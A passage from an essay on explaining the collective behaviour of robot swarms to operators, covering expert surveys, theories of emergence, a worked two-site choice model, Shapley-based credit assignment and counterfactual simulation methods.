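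This assumption is partly true in the hurricane case, because the operator allocates drones to areas before the search, and the right answer may be that the operator chose that allocation. Where robots choose their own tasks, an honest answer has to correct the question by explaining that nobody assigned the cluster and that the drones gathered there because of what each of them sensed and received. An interface that gave a purpose for the assignment would be giving the operator a plausible but false reason.

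### How far the six categories can be trusted

The respondents viewed failure as a builder would. They were answering a questionnaire about what they would ask to debug the swarm. A question such as "What is the response threshold function?" is useful mainly to someone who can change that function, which sets how readily a robot takes up a task. An operator in the middle of a search usually needs to know whether to wait, redirect the drones or send a ground team.

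Some evidence suggests that experience changes what people ask. In the household study by Wachowiak and colleagues, self-described novices asked a larger share of their questions about simple facts, such as what the robot had done or the state of the room. More experienced participants asked more about difficult situations and how the robot made decisions. If the same holds for swarms, a survey of operators would contain even more questions about the swarm's state than the survey of experts did. But this is a guess based on household robots, and drone operators are not novices in that sense and know a great deal about failures.

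Brandao and colleagues also relied on experts, but asked them who else would want explanations. The experts expected engineers on a warehouse floor to ask about the current plan, while managers would want to see that the system was doing as well as it could on the measures they cared about. Layout designers would want to know which changes to corridors or packing stations would help. Although these are experts' opinions about other people, they suggest that a single ranking of questions would hide large differences between users of a swarm.

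The choice of failures also shaped the counts. A swarm that stops on its way somewhere prompts questions about its route, while one that misses casualties prompts questions about how many robots saw them and whether the robots agreed. A third case in which the swarm split in two, or succeeded but used three times the expected battery power, would probably have produced a different order. Because both cases were failures, the survey also provides little evidence about what people would ask when a swarm does something surprising that turns out well.

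The experts' explanations were guesses as well. The published descriptions of the two failures give no cause, and the experts filled in the missing details differently. One blamed too little training in that environment, which implies a learned controller. Another blamed fixed probabilities of switching between states, which implies a hand-built one. The 24 mentions of consensus are therefore evidence that experts readily think of disagreement among robots, but not that it causes a quarter of swarm failures.

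One author analysed the replies, and the team then met several times to split, change, remove or add categories. Naiseh and colleagues do not report having a second person sort the replies independently. Wachowiak and colleagues had two coders independently sort 96 of their questions. The coders agreed on 79 per cent, and agreement remained substantial after correction for chance (a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). The swarm survey has no similar figure, so the smaller differences between its categories mean little. Communication has six debugging questions, architecture six and hardware five, so moving one or two would change their order. Consensus leads communication by 18 to 6, and would still lead if several questions were reclassified.

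A second coder would have had difficulty with these categories, because some name a subject and others name a cause. Limited communication appears under three of them. A poor connection between robots counts as communication, a question about bandwidth counts as hardware, and a small number of links per robot counts as architecture. A lack of consensus can be both an explanation and something that needs explaining. The robots may have failed to report a casualty because they could not agree on the casualty's features, but perhaps they could not agree because a faulty radio lost messages. In that case, consensus, communication and hardware are three stages of one failure.

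Sorting each question by both its topic and the kind of answer it needs would remove much of this confusion. "How many robots detected the casualties?" and "Why did only two robots detect them?" are both about detection, but the first needs a state report and the second needs a cause. An engineer could then see which questions a log and a good display would already answer, and which require a method for tracing causes.

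### Caveats and later work

Naiseh and colleagues do not claim that their analysis is complete. They note that the results reflect only the views of swarm experts who answered an online questionnaire, and they propose using the categories as a starting point for deeper studies with other people involved in swarms. They chose a questionnaire because there was little earlier research and it let them gather many experts' views quickly.

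The experts worried that explanations could distract a busy operator or rely on outdated information. They also expected explanations to become much harder to produce as swarms grow. One said that explaining a swarm of 100 could be extremely demanding, and another thought that irrelevant information would increase exponentially with the number of robots. Neither expert gave a measurement, and the growth presumably depends on the question. Counting the drones that have detected a casualty is easy at any swarm size if their reports arrive, but finding which of several thousand messages caused a false consensus is much harder.

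The survey first appeared as a conference paper in 2022, and the proceedings followed in 2024. Since then, no published study appears to have repeated it with operators or tested the six categories on a new set of questions. The three researchers who wrote it also took part in the later experiment by Abioye and colleagues, but that experiment was about predictions, not the six categories. Boggess and colleagues came closer to extending the survey by generating answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions for robots without central control. They took these question types from earlier work on explaining single robots and centrally controlled teams, so their study does not show whether swarm operators would ask such questions.

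## Whether behaviour that no robot planned can be explained

When a swarm gathers at one of two sites, an operator may ask why it chose that site, and the honest reply is that nobody chose it. A sceptic could go further and argue that such an outcome has no explanation:

1. Explaining an action means citing the reasons or the plan of whoever performed it.
2. No robot in a swarm has a reason or a plan for what the group ends up doing.
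3. So what the group ends up doing has no explanation.

Anyone who accepts the National Academies' definition, which limits explanations to rationales, has accepted most of the sceptic's case that behaviour no robot planned cannot be explained. But the argument moves from a claim about actions to one about outcomes, and many outcomes are not actions. Unless the sceptic can show that a swarm gathers at a site in the same sense that a person goes to the shops, the demand for reasons does not apply.

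### Reasons, causes and design choices

People have a fairly definite idea of what makes an action intentional. *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents* (Malle, 2010) describes experiments by Malle and Joshua Knobe in which participants rated how intentional 20 behaviours were. The participants largely agreed, whether or not they had been given a definition. Under the concept they shared, an agent acts intentionally when it wants an outcome, believes the behaviour will bring it about, intends to perform the behaviour, is aware of doing so, and has enough skill to succeed by more than luck.

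A swarm that gathers at one site meets hardly any of these conditions. Each robot may have something like a goal, such as picking a site and going there, but no robot has a belief about where the group will end up, and no part of the system intends it. The nearest match is skill, since a well-designed swarm reliably settles on a single site. Malle points out that listeners immediately hear the difference between "I slept in" and "I overslept." The gathering is more like oversleeping, which nobody does for a reason but which a flat battery in the alarm clock can explain.

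Even intentional actions can be explained without giving the person's reasons. Knobe and Malle distinguish explanations that give reasons from those that cite causes, especially stable traits. "She wanted to get home before dark" and "she has always been impatient" can both explain why someone drove fast, but only the first states her goal.

Although no robot in a swarm has a plan for the group, someone else may have one. An engineer who wants all the robots at one site can write a rule that draws robots to popular sites, and that intention partly explains why they ended up together. Design choices explain less when nobody wanted the outcome. If the same rule leads every robot into a dead end, the engineer's reasons explain why the robots follow one another, but the operator needs to know what happened during the mission to understand why they went there.

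Scientists routinely explain things that nobody planned. *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 1999) gives the examples of plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes without predicting when they will occur, and electrostatics, which explains lightning without predicting where it will strike. Epstein also argues that a description of an individual bee can explain the hive if it includes the bee's rules for dealing with other bees. The same is true of drones in a flock, whose programs include rules for responding to neighbours.

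### Outcomes that only a simulation can derive

A sceptic could make a better argument by accepting that causes explain behaviour, but claiming that the only way to work out the group's behaviour from the robots' rules is to go through every step for every robot. No explanation could then be shorter than a complete replay, which would be far too long to help an operator.

The philosopher Mark Bedau describes outcomes of this kind in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's external conditions and the rules governing its parts, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules to all the parts one moment at a time. The external conditions are the starting state, anything that later enters or leaves the system, and every chance event.

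Bedau's main illustration is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either alive or dead. At every tick, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive. Some patterns are easy to work out on paper, such as a two-by-two block of living cells, which never changes. But a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows wildly and scatters debris, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it. Running it shows that it settles down after 1,103 ticks.

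Even an extremely fast calculator would have to go through the ticks to reach the answer, though it would finish sooner, so the obstacle is not a human limitation. Bedau sees nothing mysterious in this, because the parts of a weakly emergent system and their interactions produce everything that happens. He rejects strong emergence, in which a whole has causal powers that its parts cannot account for, as "uncomfortably like magic" and of no use to science.

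*Varieties of Emergence* defines a weakly emergent phenomenon differently, as one that is unexpected given the principles governing the lower level. Weak emergence in this sense does not threaten explanation, because people stop being surprised once they have worked out the cause. Philosophers also dispute whether Bedau's version describes the world or only the limits of knowledge, and *Strengthening Weak Emergence* mentions critics who hold the second view. This dispute matters little to an operator, because a derivation that nobody can shorten is equally unreadable either way.

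It is hard to say which swarm behaviours are weakly emergent, meaning that they can be derived only by simulation. Bedau concedes that there is generally no proof of this for a given outcome, so the evidence is usually that nobody has found another way to derive it. Weak emergence is also a property of particular outcomes rather than whole systems. In the Game of Life, the future of a block is obvious and that of the R pentomino is not, although both follow the same rule. Likewise, an engineer may be able to derive some of a swarm's outcomes in a few lines but need a full simulation for others.

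The objection also assumes that explaining an outcome requires deriving it in full. Explaining the exact position of every robot after 40 minutes might require every earlier step, but operators seldom ask for that. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* gives the example of a transit strike that causes a huge traffic jam. The combined histories of all the cars would explain the jam, but they would obscure the fact that different cars would also have jammed, because the strike had pushed traffic density above a critical level.

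Some outcomes can be explained only by the history of the individual parts. In the Game of Life, a glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid, and a glider gun is an arrangement of cells that emits gliders at regular intervals. An irregular mess of cells might also happen to emit six evenly spaced gliders. Bedau argues that the type of arrangement explains the gun's stream of gliders, because many other arrangements of the same type would also have produced one. The six gliders from the mess have no explanation beyond the history of the individual cells.

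This contrast is useful only if we can describe the relevant type without mentioning the result. Saying that the stream would survive any change that left a glider gun in place is nearly circular, because a glider gun is defined as a pattern that emits gliders. The traffic example avoids this problem because we can count the cars before knowing whether a jam will follow.

### Growing the pattern from the rules

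Bedau turns to simulation when shorter derivations fail, while Epstein treats it as a test that any explanation of how a pattern forms has to pass. Epstein's motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." To explain a pattern of settlement or a distribution of wealth, a researcher puts simulated individuals into a simulated setting, gives them simple local rules and checks whether the pattern appears.

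In logical notation, the motto is ∀x(¬Gx ⊃ ¬Ex), meaning that if nobody has generated a pattern x, nobody has explained it. But Epstein says that rules which reproduce a pattern are only a candidate explanation, and possibly a weak one. He gives the example of a mathematical procedure that draws a very convincing fern in an order in which no real fern grows. It starts with the tip, then adds a few outer branches and a piece of the root before returning to the tip.

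A swarm engineer could mistake a rule that reproduces the swarm's behaviour for the rule the robots followed. Robots may all gather at one site because they follow marks left by earlier robots or because they copy the majority of their nearest neighbours. Simulations of either rule could reproduce the gathering, even though the real robots used only one. Epstein's remedy is to test the rules at the level of the individual, for example in a psychology laboratory when the individuals are people. Swarm engineers are better placed to do this than social scientists because they can usually inspect the controller, but they are less certain about the terrain, faulty sensors and messages that never arrived.

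*Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) describes the reverse procedure, in which a researcher starts with the target pattern and evolves individuals that generate it. The procedure may produce rules nobody had thought of, but it makes checking them against the real individuals even more important.

A simulation that fails to produce the pattern can be just as informative. Epstein and colleagues simulated the Anasazi people of Long House Valley in Arizona between AD 800 and 1300, using a detailed reconstruction of the valley's water, drought and potential for growing maize. The simulated population fell sharply around 1300 but did not disappear, whereas the real Anasazi left the valley altogether. One interpretation, according to Epstein, is that institutions or culture contributed to their departure as well as the environment. If a simulation with the correct controller and map never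 reproduces a swarm's failure, the engineer has probably left something out of it, such as a broken radio.

When a simulation involves chance, a single run is weak evidence for its rules. Epstein recommends running it many times with different random numbers and seeing where the real history falls among the simulated ones. Rules that typically produce something like the real history explain it better than rules that rarely do.

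Critics reply that reproducing a pattern is not the same as understanding it. Someone could watch 500 simulated robots gather at a site and still not know why they gathered. Bedau partly agrees, saying that derivations by simulation can be too detailed and unstructured for anyone to understand how they work. Some philosophers go further and hold that the step-by-step history allows someone to predict the larger pattern but does nothing to explain it. Mathematicians had a similar complaint about the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, in which a computer checked a very large number of cases. The proof showed that the theorem was true, but many of them still had no sense of why.

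Epstein points out that every run of such a program is also a logical deduction. Growing a pattern and deriving it by simulation are therefore the same procedure, and the disagreement is not about that procedure. The critics are right that a single run does not explain the pattern. But an engineer can also run counterfactual simulations, and a short explanation should mention the changes that alter the outcome. Computational methods for finding causes automate such comparisons. Growing the pattern is therefore better seen as a way to find and test an explanation than as the explanation itself.

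### Two equal sites

A small example shows which questions about an unplanned outcome have short answers. Robots arrive one at a time at a fork and go to either site A or site B, which are equally good. Each robot leaves an electronic mark at the entrance it takes. The next robot senses the marks and makes a random choice, picking A with probability

P(A) = (k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n)

where A and B are the numbers of earlier robots that chose each site. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues used a formula of this form for ants. The constant k works like a stock of imaginary earlier choices for each site, so the first few real choices make little difference. The exponent n sets how strongly popularity attracts the next robot. In this example, k is 20 and n is 2.

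If 10 robots have chosen A and 5 have chosen B, the formula gives 30² / (30² + 25²) = 900/1,525, or about 0.59. If 60 have chosen A and 20 have chosen B, it gives 6,400/8,000, or 0.80.

| Earlier choices of A and B | A's share so far | Probability that the next robot picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | none yet | 0.50 |
| 10 and 5 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 60 and 20 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

At 10 and 5, the probability is lower than A's share so far, so that share tends to fall back towards a half. At 60 and 20, the probability is higher than the share, so A's share tends to rise. When n is 2, an even split becomes unstable after 2k choices, here 40. A small imbalance tends to shrink as a proportion of the total before that point and to grow after it, and in the long run nearly all the robots go to one site.

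The robots gather at one site rather than splitting because each choice makes the same choice more likely next time, and under this rule the effect is strong enough that a lead tends to grow. If n were 1, robots would still favour the more popular site, but a lead would not tend to grow as a share of the total, and A's final share would usually settle between about 35 and 65 per cent. An engineer can work this out mathematically without simulating any robots, so the gathering is still emergent, but not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

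The sites are equally good and the formula treats them identically, so only the early robots' chance choices can explain why A won rather than B. When 10 robots have chosen A and 5 have chosen B, the next robot picks A with a probability of only 0.59, but A already has about an 88 per cent chance of eventually winning. If the first 15 robots had split the other way, B would have had the same advantage.

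Someone with a record of every random draw could replay the mission and work out that A would win, but there is probably no quicker way to do it. The choice of A is in this way like the accidental stream of gliders, while the gathering at one site is like the traffic jam. Both happened in the same mission under the same rule, so whether a swarm is explainable depends on which question someone wants answered.

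"By chance, and early on" is a useful explanation for an operator, even if it may sound like a refusal to explain. It means that A has no hidden advantage and that the next mission may well end at B. The operator can also test it. If ten missions in a row ended at A, each starting without any marks, chance alone would be a poor explanation, because with equal sites this would happen in only about one in a thousand sets of ten missions. An engineer should then check whether one entrance is easier to reach or the sensors are biased.

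Real sites are seldom exactly equal, so the explanation for a swarm's choice will often combine quality and luck. Suppose site A is slightly better than site B, and the swarm chooses A in 70 of 100 simulated repeats. The difference in quality explains why the swarm chooses A more often, but chance can still lead it to B without any malfunction.

### Saying that the swarm "wanted to"

It would be simpler to tell the operator that the swarm wanted to go to A. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of such language. In what he calls the intentional stance, people predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. They can also predict its behaviour from what it is made of, which is the physical stance, or from what it is built to do, which is the design stance. People usually take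 the intentional stance towards a chess computer because they cannot follow its circuits. Dennett holds that if this stance reliably predicts the computer's moves, there is no deeper fact about whether it really wants to win.

On this view, statements about what a swarm wants should be judged by the predictions they support. In the two-site example, "the swarm wants to gather at one site" does fairly well because it lets an operator correctly predict that the robots will still converge if someone removes a few of them or alters the early counts.

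"The swarm wanted A" is a worse explanation, though it fits the robots' behaviour for a while within a mission. If the counts are 60 and 20 and the operator sends ten robots to B, the next robot will still pick A with a probability of 0.72. But an agent that wanted A would normally choose it again the next day, and this swarm is just as likely to choose B. A rational agent would also switch if B turned out to be better, but these robots would not, because they sense only the marks. Talk of wanting would suit Roundtree and colleagues' simulated aircraft better, because the scouts in that swarm assess the value of each site.

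The shorthand poorly explains why a swarm did something, even when it predicts well what the swarm will do. Nothing in the two-site swarm wanted A, and telling an operator that the swarm wanted it leaves out the marks, which someone would have to change to get a different result.

People find this way of talking natural, however. *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* (Waytz and Young, 2011) cites earlier research, including a 2002 study by O'Laughlin and Malle of how people explain what groups do, which found that people attribute more mind to groups that are cohesive or act jointly. A flock that turns as one looks cohesive and seems to act jointly, so observers are likely to credit it with a purpose. Malle notes that even infants use self-propelled motion to identify agents. These findings explain why the language is tempting, but they don't show that it is accurate.

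Waytz and Young also found that the more mind people attributed to a group, the less they attributed to its members. They studied groups of people, such as companies, so it is uncertain whether the result extends to robots. If it does, an operator who thinks of the swarm as a single mind may be slower to suspect that three robots with bad sensors caused the problem.

Describing a swarm as if it had intentions could also affect blame. Knobe found that whether people judge a side effect to be intentional depends on whether it was good or bad, and that they blame someone for a bad side effect more readily than they praise someone for a good one. *The Group Knobe Effect* (2019) describes similar experiments on groups and presents them as evidence that people intuitively attribute agency and responsibility to groups. If a swarm damages a building while searching it, a display that has been describing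 what the swarm "wants" may encourage people to blame the swarm instead of its designers or operator.

Designers can describe the group as a whole without giving it a motive. For example, "The swarm is converging on A" accurately reports the swarm's state and lets the operator anticipate the next few minutes. If the operator asks why, the interface could display that the early robots happened to pick A and that later ones followed their marks.

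## Tracing a collective outcome to its causes

Anyone who knows the formula in the two-site example can work out why the robots gather. A swarm controlled by a neural network is harder to analyse, because nobody wrote its rules or can read its thousands of numerical weights as instructions. Engineers can still experiment on it. They can change one thing (an observation, a robot, the plan or an event during the mission), rerun the controller or the whole mission, and check whether the outcome changes.

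### From one robot's observations to the group's pattern

*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, July 2026) presents a two-stage framework. The first stage traces a robot's action to what the robot observes, and the second traces the group's pattern to those individual actions.

The main task is a simulated chase. Predators and prey each sense at most the six nearest predators and six nearest prey, and choose how sharply to turn and how hard to accelerate. A predator gains a point when it touches a prey, and the prey loses one. Using energy incurs a small penalty, as does touching the walls in a walled arena. The prey learned to herd when predators were present, to flock in one direction when there were none, and to swirl around the walled arena, although nothing in the reward encourages them to stay together.

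The first step uses SHAP, a standard technique for estimating how much each input contributes to a network's output. To measure the effect of the nearest predator's position, a program compares the turn the network outputs when given the real position with the turn it outputs when given a position from another recorded moment. It averages this difference over many combinations of the other inputs. Mi and colleagues did this with data from 50 prey over 500 time steps. The nearest predator's position had the largest effect on turning, while no input had much effect on acceleration.

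SHAP values need careful interpretation. In one result, the two coordinates of the predator's position received different values, although the simulated world is the same in every direction and they should matter equally. Mi and colleagues attribute this partly to directional bias in the recorded data. SHAP values can also mislead when observations vary together. Prey fleeing the same predator tend to end up near one another, so a neighbour's position gives information about the predator's. Replacing one position while keeping the other may give the network a scene that never occurred in training, and its response may reveal little about how it normally behaves.

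An observation can also have a high SHAP value without the group needing it. To test which observations were needed, Mi and colleagues hid some of them, trained new networks and tested these with 20 random seeds. The prey still aligned and gathered without their neighbours' headings, but lost all coordination without relative positions. The first result is surprising because hand-written flocking models usually include a rule for matching neighbours' headings.

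However, retraining shows only whether prey can learn to coordinate without an observation. The original network may have relied on headings even though a new one learned to coordinate without them. Another test avoided this problem by keeping the trained network and fixing the prey's acceleration at its maximum. The prey still formed compact groups, so herding did not require changes in acceleration.

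In the second stage, a program places a virtual prey somewhere in the arena, computes what it would observe there, and records how sharply the network would make it turn. The real agents cannot sense the virtual prey, so it does not disturb them. Repeating the measurement across the arena produces a map of responses at one moment, which Mi and colleagues call an Agent Response Map.

On these maps, the turning rate changed abruptly along the boundary of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which divides the arena by which predator is nearest. With two predators in an open field, the boundary is the line of points equally far from both. Prey on opposite sides turn in different directions because they are escaping different predators. The simulated prey gathered at this boundary and moved along it. A likely reason is that a prey fleeing one predator eventually crosses the line, finds the other predator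 nearer and turns back. If so, prey can end up together simply because they all avoid predators in the same way.

A map alone cannot show that prey will gather, because the real agents never react to the virtual one. Mi and colleagues therefore also tracked the real prey's distance from the boundary over time. This distance settled at about 0.05 in the simulation's units, rose when the predators moved, and fell back within 30 seconds after they stopped. Prey following three older, hand-written flocking models settled about twice as far from the boundary.

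In the walled arena, either the predators or the walls might have caused the swirling. To separate the two effects, the researchers made each prey observe the nearest predator as being at the prey's own position, which left it no direction to flee. The prey still swirled, so the walls were enough to produce the pattern.

In the second task, simulated robots had to cooperate to fill a star or a letter B without colliding. The maps showed the output of the critic, a network that estimates future reward, instead of the action a robot would take. The estimate was highest in the empty middle of the shape, and this peak moved towards the edge as the middle filled. These maps are weaker evidence about the robots' behaviour because a separate network chooses their actions. The pattern is also less surprising because the reward already required robots to explore empty regions.

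The Voronoi finding does not explain all of the behaviour, because prey also flocked when there were no predators and therefore no such boundary. Mi and colleagues call the boundary the prey's "desired" target, but the reward does not include it, and prey that merely avoid the nearest predator could end up there.

Mi and colleagues report no test with operators and no results from physical robots. An operator would probably learn little from a coloured map of turning rates. An explanation such as "The prey are gathering midway between the predators because each one turns away from the nearer predator" might be more useful, but the framework does not produce one. A person still has to recognise the lines on the map and put their meaning into words.

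### Dividing the credit among robots

SHAP is based on a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among the players in a cooperative game. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, apply the method to teams of learning agents by treating each agent as a player. The Shapley value of robot i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

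where n is the number of robots and the sum covers every group S that does not include robot i. The term v(S) is what group S achieves, |S| is its size, and the second bracket is what robot i adds by joining. The first bracket is a weight that makes the total equal to robot i's average contribution over all the orders in which the robots could join.

Suppose two scouts each find four casualties but can report them only through a relay robot. The full team reports eight casualties, one scout with the relay reports four, and any group without the relay reports none. The relay by itself also reports none. Three robots can join in six orders:

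| Order of joining | Scout A adds | Scout B adds | Relay adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, relay | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| B, A, relay | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| A, relay, B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B, relay, A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Relay, A, B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Relay, B, A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2** | **2** | **4** |

The formula gives the same answer. For the relay, the four possible groups S are the empty group, A alone, B alone, and both scouts, so its value is (1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × 4) + (1/6 × 4) + (1/3 × 8) = 4. The relay receives half the credit although it found nobody, whereas a display that counted only detections would give it none.

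These shares add up to the team's total of eight, so they are suitable for dividing credit but less suitable for deciding which robot to protect. The team would lose all eight reports if it lost the relay, whose share is four, and four reports if it lost one scout, whose share is two. An operator who must choose which robot gets the last charged battery needs to know these losses.

The difference is clearer when the team has a backup robot. If a second relay could do the whole job, losing either relay alone would not reduce the number of reports. The Shapley values would still credit each relay with about 1.3 reports and each scout with about 2.7. The relays get credit because the team needs at least one of them, but this could mislead an operator who wants to know whether one relay can safely land.

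The computation needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of robots, because n robots have 2ⁿ possible groups. There are eight groups for three robots, about a million for 20 and more than a thousand trillion for 50. When chance affects the mission, each group must also be simulated many times.

Heuillet and colleagues reduce the computation by sampling. For each robot, a program repeatedly picks a random group, simulates a mission with and without that robot, and averages the differences. With 1,000 comparisons per robot, a game with five agents took about ten hours on a six-core desktop processor. Doing the same for 100 robots would require 20 times as many runs and take more than eight days, even if each mission took no longer to simulate.

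Sampling was fairly accurate in a chase with three predators. When all three moved at the same speed, the estimates differed from the exact values by about 5 per cent on average. When their speeds differed, the error was about 8 per cent for the two faster predators and 53 per cent for the slowest. The last figure is high because the slowest predator's value was close to zero, so even a small error was large in proportion.

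Heuillet and colleagues also showed that the values can be useful for making decisions. In a game where six agents harvested apples, one agent had a value near zero. When the researchers removed that agent, the team's total reward stayed at about 450.

The result depends partly on how a robot's absence is defined. Heuillet and colleagues tried making the missing agent do nothing, act at random, or copy an action from another agent. In the apple game, the values from doing nothing and from acting at random differed by an average of 73.1 reward units. They preferred doing nothing because random agents damaged the apple supply and so lowered everyone's results. In a swarm, an idle drone may still block a route, but removing it may leave a gap that its neighbours cannot communicate across. Small groups are also a problem because three drones taken from a flock of 100 may not flock at all.

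Most importantly for an operator, these values are averages over many missions. They can show that a relay usually contributes a lot, but they cannot explain a single run or a particular action, as Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge.

### Forcing in the rejected option

"Why not?" questions are easier to answer when a planner made the choice. The first prototype by Brandao and colleagues, mentioned earlier, replans with the user's preferred path forced in to find its cost. Another prototype looks for a change to the map, such as an added obstacle, that would have made the user's expected path the best. This second method works only if the robot's path does not interfere with another robot's.

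*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison to teams whose robots have different abilities. When a user asks why a robot did not get a certain task, the program assigns it that task and rebuilds the schedule and routes, because one reassignment can delay several other robots. If the new plan is impossible, the program reports whether the robot lacks a required capability, a task would start too early, or no route exists. Otherwise, it lists the changed assignments and the larger differences in timing.

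Schneider and colleagues allow that the user may be right. Someone may have entered the wrong speed for a robot, in which case the plan is optimal only for that incorrect speed. An explanation showing that the robot would take surprisingly long over a task could expose the mistake. In a study in which 22 people each checked six plans for a search-and-rescue team, these explanations improved participants' ability to find and correct errors.

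Re-solving can also give misleading answers. Most large planners use shortcuts that don't guarantee the best plan, so the forced alternative may turn out better than the original. The correct explanation is then that the planner failed to find the better plan. Even with an ideal planner, several answers may be true at once. A robot may have avoided a path because of its low priority, an obstacle elsewhere or the way the planner scores delays, and removing any one of these might have changed its route. Brandao and colleagues' experts therefore thought a system would have to choose which answers to give according to who was asking.

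Robots with learned controllers have no planner to run again. The closest substitute comes from Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, who check whether the robots would ever carry out the user's alternative. For example, a user might ask why two robots do not remove an obstacle before one of them fights a fire alone. The answer takes several steps:

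1. A program summarises recorded runs as a network of situations, each showing which robots have completed which tasks.
2. It searches this network for a sequence that fits the user's proposal.
3. If it finds none, it simulates more runs, starting from the situations that come closest, because the proposed order may be possible but rare.
4. If there is still no match, it finds the first task that fails, states what was missing, corrects the proposal and checks it again.

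The answer might be that the robots have to put out the fire before removing the obstacle, and that robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim. The program lists every failure in the proposal at once, so the user does not have to discover them one by one. With nine robots and five tasks, this took about two minutes.

This check shows only that the trained robots do not seem to behave as the user proposed. Unlike re-solving, it cannot show that the user's alternative would have been worse. The robots may fight the fire first because they cannot reach the obstacle until the fire is out, or because they happened to learn that order and never tried another. Explaining that they "must" fight the fire first does not distinguish between these two reasons.

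*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) describes an earlier method that answers "why not?" questions by comparing the situation in question with recorded situations in which the robots did act. It ignores robots and tasks that are irrelevant to the question. Without this filter, the program failed to finish within an hour in the larger cases, but with it, the program answered "why not?" questions about 19 warehouse robots in less than a tenth of a second. The team's later method for robots without central control, described above, makes a similar comparison.

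All three methods did well in user studies:

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, filtered comparison | 116 | 5.2 of 6 questions correct, against 2.3 with unfiltered explanations |
| 2023, proposed task orders | 88 | 3.1 of 4 correct, against 0.6 with an adapted single-robot method |
| 2025, robots without central control | 21 | Significantly more correct answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions than with merged single-robot explanations |

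These differences are large, but the tests were set up in ways that favoured the new methods. In the 2023 study, for instance, the older method explained only the first failure, and in at least one example participants needed to know about the second to answer correctly. All three studies compared one kind of explanation with another, so the results don't show how people would have done without one. Boggess and colleagues recruited participants through university mailing lists and tested whether they could use an explanation to predict what robots would do, but did not have them supervise a mission while reading it.

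### Repeating the mission when there is no planner

Some of Brandao and colleagues' experts suggested using many processors to run simulations under different conditions and see which condition changed the outcome. This approach does not need a planner, so it can work for a swarm in the strict sense.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a version for self-driving cars. Suppose a car changes lanes and a passenger asks why. A program rewinds the simulated traffic to a moment before the lane change and reruns it many times, with the other vehicles behaving somewhat differently each time. It then checks which events tend to accompany the lane change. If the car usually changes lanes when the vehicle in front slows down and seldom does otherwise, the program names the slowing vehicle as a cause. The program can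 also compare the car's rewards in runs with and without the lane change and answer that changing lanes got the car to its destination sooner.

The second kind of answer makes sense for a car with a goal, but a flock has no goal that could explain its turn. The first kind transfers more easily, but it relies on correlation, and two events can occur together because a third caused both. In a drone search, strong wind might weaken the radio links and blur the camera images. Runs with weak links would then contain more missed casualties even if the weak links caused none of the misses. To separate these causes, an engineer has to set the link quality directly without changing the wind.

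Suppose a swarm misses one casualty, and its log shows that a relay drone lost its radio link in minute 12. An engineer reruns the simulated mission 400 times from minute 11, with different random events each time. The link fails in 200 runs and works in the other 200.

| Relay's link | Runs that miss the casualty | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | 150 of 200 | 75 per cent |
| Works | 50 of 200 | 25 per cent |

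The failed link therefore raises the chance of missing the casualty by about 50 percentage points, plus or minus eight or nine points because the number of runs is limited. Halving that margin would take four times as many runs.

The engineer still can't be certain that the failed link caused the miss in the real mission. Of every 100 missions in which the link fails, 75 miss the casualty. At most 25 of those would have missed the casualty anyway, so the failed link caused at least 50 of the 75 misses. If the simulator is accurate, there is at least a two-thirds chance that the failed link caused the real miss. An operator could be told: "The relay's lost link was probably the reason, but the swarm might have missed this person even with a working link."

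The answer also depends on where the repeats begin. In the two-site example, repeating the run from the start would show that A had no built-in advantage. Repeating it from just after the first 15 choices would show how much A's early lead mattered.

An engineer can use this dependence to find when things went wrong. If repeats from minutes 5, 10 and 11 miss the casualty about a quarter of the time, but repeats from minute 13 miss it three-quarters of the time, something important happened between minutes 11 and 13. This helps locate the "core event" that the planning experts wanted explanations to identify. Some failures have no such event, because the odds worsen gradually as many drones drift slightly off course.

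### Backup causes and inaccurate simulators

Testing one suspected cause at a time fails when several faults were each enough to produce the outcome. Suppose the relay's link was down and the camera on the only drone above the casualty was also broken. Repairing only the link in simulation would not help because there would be no image to send, and repairing only the camera would not help because the image could not get through. Neither fault seems to matter when tested separately, even though fixing both would have saved the search.

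The engineer therefore has to test combinations. Ten suspected faults have 1,024 combinations, and running each 200 times would take more than 200,000 simulated missions. Someone has to shorten the list first, and a fault that nobody suspects won't be tested. Shapley values could assign each fault a share of the failure, but a plain statement that both had to be fixed may help an operator more.

All these repeated runs also depend on the simulator. Gyevnar and colleagues found that their method still identified the right causes when they varied the accuracy of the model that predicts traffic. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to swarms, because good traffic models are widely available and cars on a marked road have fewer options than drones in a storm. A small error in one drone's position can also change which neighbours it receives messages from, and the effect can spread through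 them to change the whole group's course.

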